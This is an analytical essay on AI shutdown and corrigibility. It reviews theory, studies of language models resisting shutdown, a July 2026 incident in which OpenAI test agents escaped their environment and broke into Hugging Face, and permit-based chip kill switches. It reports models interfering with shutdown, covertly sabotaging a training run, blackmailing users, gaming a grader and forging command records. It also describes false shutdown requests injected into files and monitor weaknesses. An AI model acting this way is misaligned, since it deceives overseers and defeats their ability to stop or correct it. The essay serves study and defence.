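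An AI that resists shutdown during a harmless task therefore doesn't count as a failure. Thorstad also argues that an urgent request changes what the AI believes and wants. If people ask it to stop because they fear a catastrophe, their request is evidence of danger, which gives an AI that cares even moderately about people a reason to comply. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI can fall short of doing everything people want and still care enough to heed an emphatic warning rather than destroy them.

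This is a fair reply to anyone who infers extinction directly from the shutdown theorems, but it leaves out a lot as a standard for building machines. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the criteria on deception, on repairing safety measures and on preserving people's ability to correct the system. An AI could meet the narrower standard even if its shutdown button had been broken for a year, since no request would reach it, or if oversight had lapsed and nobody was making requests.

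Thorstad's narrower standard also depends on people recognising the danger in time, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory failed to do. The standard permits an AI to resist correction during ordinary work, and the AI might use that time to gain resources or copy itself. By the time its actions clearly threatened a catastrophe, it might be too late to stop it. Developers would do better to require compliance in harmless cases too, where they can test it safely.

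### Whether corrigibility is stable

MIRI, where three of the 2015 paper's four authors worked, has since concluded that corrigibility goes against the nature of a capable agent. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces its argument. An agent that pursues a goal well will also tend to keep people from changing that goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence. People would similarly refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, even if they knew they would enjoy it afterwards. Solving hard problems also means finding ways around obstacles, and a developer's restrictions are obstacles, so training an AI to be more capable strengthens the kind of thinking that would get around them. Developers could try to teach the AI to make an exception and accept correction, but MIRI expects the exception to be fragile and to fail as the AI becomes smarter.

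MIRI also draws on its own failures. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes workshops at which mathematicians tried to design an AI that would let people press a button to switch its goal. Each fix led to another problem, much as utility indifference led to the coin example. MIRI reasons that if corrigibility had a natural form, it would probably have shown up in such simple models. This is modest evidence, since few people worked on the problem and MIRI acknowledges that the world has barely tried. Hudson's procedure now meets four of the five requirements in a simple model, and the fifth with the extension for other agents. It doesn't answer MIRI's worry that a developer who rewards corrigible behaviour in training may get an AI that has only a similar-looking disposition and behaves differently from a corrigible AI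 in new situations.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful in a 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*. Instead of trying to add an exception to an agent that has its own goal, as MIRI does, he starts with an agent trained to do what its overseer would want now. He argued that overseers want to stay informed, keep control and be able to fix mistakes, so an agent that is even roughly right about their wishes will help them do so. It will report its flaws and avoid building successors that they could not correct. Each correction makes it better at this, which makes the next correction easier. Christiano compared corrigibility to a broad basin, in which an agent that starts out slightly wrong moves towards the centre.

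The two views differ on what happens to small errors. Suppose training produces an agent that wants its overseer to feel in control, whether or not the overseer actually is. On Christiano's view, the agent would help people discover this error. MIRI would expect the agent to hide it, because a correction would take away something the agent wants, and to hide it better as it became more capable. Christiano's mechanism works only if the agent still wants people to find its errors despite the initial one. MIRI's argument is strong against adding correctability to an agent that already has a fixed goal, but weaker against building an agent whose main aim is to remain correctable. Nobody has shown that training can reliably produce such an agent, or how to distinguish it from one that only wants approval.

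Christiano's agent would want people to be able to correct it, so it would have a direct reason to repair a broken update channel or report the fault. The formal designs mostly lack such a reason. A long break in contact would be a harder test, because the agent would stop receiving the corrections that are supposed to make it more corrigible. It would have to stay willing to be corrected while it learned new things, rewrote its software and built other systems, with nobody checking the results. If Christiano is right, it would still be asking for corrections when people returned, but if MIRI is right, an error too small for anyone to notice beforehand could by then have given it a reason to keep them out.

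## Tests of whether language models allow shutdown

The designs in the previous section exist mainly in proofs and small experiments. Today's language models learned their behaviour from text and from rewards for completing tasks, so researchers can find out whether they allow shutdown only by ordering a shutdown and observing what happens. Most of these tests end a single session rather than every running copy of the model.

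### A shutdown notice before the work is done

Much of the debate concerns *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. They put a language model in a restricted computing environment and asked it to solve a short series of maths problems. The model ran a command to fetch each problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. After a few problems, it received a notice that the machine would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model could then finish its task only by interfering with the shutdown mechanism.

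The study covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered with shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, Thorstad reports. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that the study ran more than 100,000 trials and that the highest rate of interference was 97%, despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

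Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is fair if the user has told the model to allow shutdown, but people may also need to stop an agent whose user didn't mention shutdown.

A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the test on OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. Given the small sample, the two results are compatible.

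### The case for ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The model is told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but it can't do both, and neither instruction has clear priority. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

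| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

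The team counted a response as a failure unless the model immediately asked for the next problem, so the 93% failure rate in the first row includes harmless responses such as submitting answers early. With the clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each test. The BlueDot participant then tried DeepMind's wording in Palisade's environment, and o4-mini complied in all 100 runs.

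Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. In the first condition, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. In the second condition, which had far fewer failures, the share was 89%. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game assumes that this is another puzzle.

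Palisade's researchers replied that ambiguity could not explain why some models still interfered after being clearly told which instruction took priority, or why instructions worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message. Gemini's output had also suggested that the test was suspicious because the problems were so simple, but harder problems made almost no difference in Palisade's trials. DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording and agreed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. It concluded that the models are too sensitive to wording for this environment to show whether they have a mild preference for staying on.

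The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *All Compute Is Food*, Ladish attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive as such. The two sides still disagree about how much that should worry people. A critic of DeepMind's post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and that developers cannot write an exception for every harmful shortcut in advance. A defender replied that if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, they can rule out the most dangerous behaviour with a general rule.

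The critic's argument is stronger where oversight lapses, because nobody is there to clarify an ambiguous instruction. DeepMind itself regards the result as a sign of accident risk. DeepMind's perfect scores also don't rule out rare failures. If a model complies in all 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures per million shutdown requests.

### ShutdownMod

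A test built around one invented scenario may not predict behaviour elsewhere, and once researchers publish it, later models may train on it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of work that agents have already done, including the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The researchers cut a record off at some point, insert a shutdown request there, and give the shortened record to the model they are testing, which responds as if it had been doing the work.

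The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as resistance. The request has six versions: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, an urgent incident elsewhere that needs the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a budget that has almost run out.

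The tasks come from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains real software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains difficult command-line jobs; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent. Seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six requests and ten cutting points make 63,000 planned tests. The first three columns of figures below give the rate of resistance. The last two give the share of Terminal-Bench tests in which the model did not clearly choose to stop, first with the signature check and then, in a smaller set of runs, without it.

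| Model | Resisted, SWE-bench | Resisted, Terminal-Bench | Resisted, SWE-chat | No clear stop, with check | No clear stop, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
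| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Resistance was rare in most models, but a model that never resisted did not necessarily stop every time. Anthropic's Fable 5 never resisted on Terminal-Bench, yet 6.1% of its replies contained neither a valid decision nor any work on the task. Biyani and colleagues count such replies as resistance only in the runs without the signature check, which exaggerates the check's benefit. In the last two columns, the same rule applies to both sets of runs, and six of the seven models still did worse without the check. DeepSeek did much better without the check, perhaps because it had trouble with the procedure.

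A model that readily obeys shutdown requests may also obey false ones. Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working, again without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Grok 4.6 obeyed 15, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. An attacker could use such requests to disable an agent.

Some of the resistance looks like confusion. In 18.5% of the resisting replies on SWE-chat that Biyani and colleagues could classify, the model accepted the shutdown order but chose the option to postpone. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, but few of these models used the check that would have shown whether it was genuine. Kimi K3 took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But in other replies,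 including 26% of those on SWE-chat, the model put the task ahead of the order. About 61% of the resistance on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine.

Models from the same developer can differ widely in how reliably they stop. In a further test, 19 models received a plain order to stop during SWE-bench tasks, with no signature check. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped every time, but its Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks. A small Qwen model had the highest failure rate, at 78%.

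Biyani and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the method. It records a model's reply without carrying out its commands, so a decision to stop does not end any running process. All the tasks involve software. The goals come from the instructions, so the results don't show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training. The method also tests only what happens after the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

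### Models that act against people without refusing to stop

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research agents. In the scenario, the agent had objected to a training run on welfare grounds, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one trial, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it. The same model resisted no more than about 1% of the requests in each part of ShutdownMod.

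The two results are compatible, since a model can obey a direct order and still work against its operators when no order applies. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rate is not a prediction of what happens in ordinary use. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, although they often interfered openly.

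In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was misleading investors. He told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it wrote to warn the investors. Many people would approve of its motive, but it ignored the order to stop once he was gone, which is the behaviour that matters when oversight lapses.

In a University of California study that Fortune (2026) describes, models also acted to keep other models from being shut down. If they do the same in real use, that would weaken the case for having one AI model monitor another.

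In 2025, researchers gave Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers blackmailed a user in scenarios like this. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. Developers can evidently train against a failure they know about, but this is weaker evidence that they can prevent failures nobody has tested for.

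### Overriding a model that does not stop

For now, an operator seldom needs a model's agreement to stop it. Munirathinam gave agents a routine task and sent a message partway through telling them to halt. When the six models could decide whether to obey, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those stops came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the surrounding software ended the session as soon as the message appeared, all 120 trials stopped. The design guaranteed this result because the model got no further turn.

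In an earlier experiment, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini acknowledged a halt message that came with the output of a command. Both always acknowledged one that came as part of the conversation, but still continued to the end of the task.

Palisade's trials had the same protection. A model that blocked the shutdown mechanism could at most finish a few more maths problems, because the researchers still controlled the program running it. The tests therefore measure whether a model tends to resist, but provide little evidence about whether its resistance would succeed. A superintelligence might resist less often than Grok 4 did and still be far more dangerous if it could prevent a second attempt to stop it.

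### What the results show about a more capable system

A model that resists shutdown in a test provides stronger evidence than one that complies. Even one case of interference shows that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but a model might comply only when it thinks somebody is testing it. Palisade says of its own field that behavioural studies mostly prove that something can happen, and that they become less reliable as models get better at understanding their situation.

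Running more tests helps only if the system sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Suppose a system resists only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, and that it wrongly becomes sure in a fraction *p* of tests. The chance that *n* tests reveal any resistance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a hundred, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing the system. If *p* is one in ten thousand, even 1,000 tests have less than a 10% chance. A superintelligence might never make the mistake, in which case no number of tests would expose it.

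Biyani and colleagues tested how recognisable their tests are by asking two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was above 0.9 for both benchmarks. For SWE-chat it was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. Recorded work therefore makes a more convincing test, although the shutdown request makes it much easier to recognise. The judges' estimates also don't show whether the tested model thought it was being evaluated.

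A model may still misbehave when it suspects a test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it often mentioned a possible hidden puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly sabotaged the simulated laboratory more often than any other model, also voiced suspicion of a test most often. A model that treats an episode as a game may break rules it would follow in a real situation. Test results can therefore overstate how much current models resist shutdown, though they can also understate resistance in a system that hides its intentions.

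*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the behaviour seen in the studies to occur in real use. The review found that evidence for self-preservation was limited to narrow experiments or a small number of studies. It warns that this does not disprove the theoretical arguments, since the predicted behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

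### Testing an agent while its supervisors are away

None of these studies measured what an agent does during a long lapse in oversight and whether people can still correct it afterwards. To test this, researchers would have to convince the agent that nobody was watching, yet keep a record that it could neither find nor alter. Each run would have to last hours or days to give the agent time to start other programs, delegate work and come to depend on resources that a shutdown would take away. The agent would also need real opportunities to prolong its run, inside an environment it could not escape.

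When the supervisors returned, they would order a shutdown and then look for anything the agent had left running. They could also break part of the update channel beforehand and see whether the agent repaired the damage, reported it or did nothing. A test that only checked whether the agent obeyed orders would miss an agent that leaves the channel broken.

The researchers would need matching runs under visible supervision to tell whether the absence of supervisors made a difference. If 1% of supervised agents and 3% of unsupervised ones resisted, they would need roughly 770 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight hours a run, that is more than 12,000 hours of agent time. A large developer could manage this by running many copies at once, but people or software would then have to examine all that activity.

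Such a test would be hardest to run on the systems where it mattered most. A capable agent that had read about earlier tests might suspect that it was always being observed, and giving it real opportunities to resist would be dangerous if it could escape the test environment. The 2026 review similarly says that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions. Some of the evidence will therefore have to come from accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026.

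## OpenAI's test agents in July 2026: how long it took to notice and stop them

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to do so. During the tests, agents left OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in the experiments in the previous section, the agents had real opportunities over several days, and nobody had planned the lapse in supervision. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, but each time the agents either kept running or soon started again.

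### Three warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around May 26 that, during training, an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and agents were accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline. The messages and internet access continued in June.

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They also found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

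Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it fail. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. The security tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI explains that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Others in the company had known about the board since May.

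Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but left the model's weights unchanged, so the model kept whatever it had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later attack while agents were using the message board and the unauthorised internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that this training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

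### The break-in and the shutdown

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. The agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on one of its machines.

OpenAI did nothing deliberate to end the attack. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish. By then, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

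Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and was about a different intrusion, by agents breaking into OpenAI's research computers. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored credentials and created a new administrator account.

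On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, two days before members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

After OpenAI stopped the test, the research model kept running elsewhere in the company. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on July 20. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model's family and locked its weights away. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, though it does not explain what was still running after July 23. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a July 28 update in which OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. On July 29 OpenAI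 shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

OpenAI had never released this model, and only a few of its staff used it. Even so, the company found another running copy six days after staff reported the shutdown complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, stayed available to customers with its normal safeguards.

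### How long each step took

The table treats May 26 as the date of the first warning, although OpenAI says only that its team noticed the behaviour around then.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First warning, about May 26 | Break-in begins, July 11 | 46 days |
| Staff let the run continue, June 27 | Break-in begins, July 11 | 14 days |
| Tests resume, July 7 | Break-in begins, July 11 | 4 days |
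| Break-in begins, July 11 | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | 8 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | OpenAI's alert, July 19 | 3 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Responders begin stopping the tests, July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | All training and use of the model stops, July 25 | 6 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | Last known copy shut down, July 29 | 10 days |

The last shutdown came 64 days after the first warning. Early coverage made the delay look shorter. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI. OpenAI's later account shows that some of its staff had seen related behaviour nearly eight weeks before that realisation.

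Most of the delay before the tests stopped was the time it took staff to recognise the problem. Once they took the July 19 alert seriously, they began stopping the runs in less than half the time the agents had taken to spread through Hugging Face's servers. But the alert came six days after the break-in had ended, so even an instant response would not have helped Hugging Face. Wiener had described this difficulty of knowing when to turn a machine off, although in this case some people had known enough to ask the question in June.

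Stopping only the June 27 run would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out came from runs that OpenAI started after July 7. It might have helped if staff had also kept the tests closed until they understood why the agents were communicating. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### Why OpenAI could still stop the agents

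The agents used other companies' machines, but the model that made their decisions ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The agents had placed only ordinary software on Hugging Face's servers, to carry out their instructions. Ending the runs at OpenAI therefore stopped the agents. OpenAI does not describe any agent copying the model's weights to an outside machine, which would have put a copy beyond the company's control.

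The research model was also easier to shut down because nobody outside OpenAI depended on it. But the wider response delayed other training. The company paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI's control was weakening, however. By July 19 agents had administrator access to a cluster of its research computers and had read credentials, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these to interfere with monitoring, though an agent trying to stay hidden would have had an obvious reason to.

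Ending a run also did not delete what its agents had stored. On July 19, agents running a different model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

### Whether the agents resisted

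Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any agent resisting shutdown. This is only weak evidence that the agents would have accepted it, because OpenAI does not report asking them to stop. Responders ended the runs from outside, much as the software did in Munirathinam's experiment, so the agents had no decision to make. Wijk and colleagues also looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response.

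The investigators saw how some agents reacted when Hugging Face cut off their access. One considered creating a new credential, found that it lacked the means and decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and also waited. Neither seems to have recognised that people were trying to stop it. In another case, an agent thought about hiding a method from the other agents, partly to avoid a "service patch". The agent may have meant that people would fix the flaw if too many agents used it, but Wijk and colleagues were unsure.

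Some agents deliberately took actions likely to make them fail their task or crash, so that the others could learn how the test worked. One agent with most of its computing budget left hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to. Agents near the end of their budgets also passed their notes to agents that could continue.

This is some evidence that each copy does not have a strong drive to keep itself running. It is less reassuring about shutdown as a whole, because an agent might accept being shut down and still try to keep a shared project going. Most of the tests in the previous section would miss this because they did not examine what one copy would do for the others.

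### What the agents did while nobody stopped them

Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of them.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. They then wrongly concluded that the grading program would check how they had obtained the answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about that program or gain access to it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents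 could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part, but in most cases these concerns had little effect on what the agents did. No agent alerted a person. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it, and some of those thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it.

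The agents worked hard to deceive the grading program and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what a command had done. The examples the investigators saw were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery could mislead people who rely on such records to decide whether to stop a run.

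The investigators had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so the figures for how many agents took part are probably more reliable than the judgements about what the agents intended.

### Faster alerts and automatic termination

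Before the incident, OpenAI had AI monitors that read the written reasoning of some of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. Since August, it has required the monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also required them for all other tool use by its more advanced Astra-class models.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the decision of June 27, when responders had traced a real problem but let the run continue. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

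Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or roughly 290 an hour. If notification and assessment each took the full 30 minutes, agents working at that pace would take about 290 more actions before the pause. According to Forlini, most of the actions in the attack failed, and the agents needed many hours to spread. An hour's delay would probably have been short enough in this case, but it would be too long for a system that could do irreversible damage in minutes.

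OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period. Some researchers want AI chips to have the same default of stopping when no one responds. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. It is separately developing tools to find and halt runs across the company by the type of agent or test, which might have shortened the ten days between the alert and the last shutdown.

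Automatic termination would work even when a supervisor is asleep, but it leaves more of the decision to software, which these agents deceived most readily. One reason for optimism is that they made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which the new monitors read. That could change if agents learned that writing certain thoughts would end their run. The termination mechanism would also have to be out of the agents' reach, which the monitoring tool's credentials were not in July.

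OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident. Staff also already had a longer warning from the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the break-in. An earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the tests, or if the software had stopped the tests without waiting for a response.

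## Computing hardware that stops unless permission is renewed

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every data-centre chip should stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. An ordinary off switch, by contrast, does nothing until somebody notices a problem and uses it. Peter Hall reported Nitzberg's idea in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2026.

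This hardware stops by default, so people can end a run by doing nothing. If the supervisors fall asleep, lose their connection or forget about the system, its permission expires and the chips halt. Command-loss timers on spacecraft use the same principle, and OpenAI plans a software version that would stop evaluations when nobody answers their alerts.

Most of the engineering for such chips comes from work on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, and smugglers evade the restrictions. A chip that needs a new licence every few days would be of little use to smugglers. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet, so the chip has to stop when no new licence arrives.

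### How a chip checks its permit

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. A regulator issues each licence as a small file. The file names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key, a secret number. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. The chip then follows four steps:

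1. When it starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any it has used before and carries a valid signature.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

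Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that would last just under a week.

Under this scheme, an owner could save up licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Someone with expensive equipment could also tamper with the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises use. The licence they return works only for that number, so an old or copied licence is useless. Each block also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would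 take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

These blocks count operations rather than time, so a system working at half speed could run for twice as long after supervision ended. Nitzberg's signal would stop it within a minute at any speed.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers both stopping a chip when its licence expires and letting it continue at reduced capacity. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that would block any chip with outdated firmware, so an owner who refused an update would lose the use of the hardware.

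That condition covers the chip's own software, not the model running on it. A regulator could extend it by refusing to renew permission for any AI system whose update channel had failed a test. Without that rule, an AI with a goal would have a reason to keep the renewal channel working but no reason to keep the update channel working.

### What exists in late 2026

Nitzberg told Hall that an AI kill switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Both of Petrie's schemes are still designs, but some of the parts exist. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 can already verify its firmware and reject older versions. In 2024 Petrie thought a firmware scheme could be ready within a year, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden chips against tampering. But in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), Nvidia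 insists that its chips have no kill switch and should never have one.

Nvidia has since built a service called Fleet Intelligence that monitors chips in data centres. According to Nvidia, newer chips sign measurements of their own configuration with certificates stored on the chip, and a remote server checks daily whether anyone has tampered with them. A licensing system would need much the same exchange. However, Nvidia's monitoring software is read-only, so a failed check produces a report but doesn't stop the chip.

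The service covers more than 100,000 chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA presented it as opt-in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will now require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) to use it if they are based outside the United States.

Another Nvidia product, Sentry, does intervene. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, which was announced in October, as a security layer on isolated hardware that monitors agents and contains threats within milliseconds. That is far faster than any permit would expire, but Sentry has to detect a threat first, whereas a permit expires even if no person or software has detected anything wrong.

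### How long a permit should last

A shorter permit stops an unsupervised system sooner but gives the renewal more chances to fail by accident. The expected number of false stops in a year is

renewals per year × chance of missing each one

The table assumes one permit for a whole system, and an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour.

| Permit lasts | Chance of missing a renewal | Most actions after supervision ends | False stops per year |
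|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.1% | 24,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.8 |
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 17 | 526 |
| 1 minute | 0.0001% | 17 | 0.53 |

A system with a daily permit can run for up to 24 hours after supervision ends. If about one renewal in a thousand fails, the system will stop by mistake about once in three years. With a one-minute permit and the same failure rate, it would stop by mistake more than once a day. The operator would have to cut the failure rate to one in a million to reduce this to about one false stop in two years.

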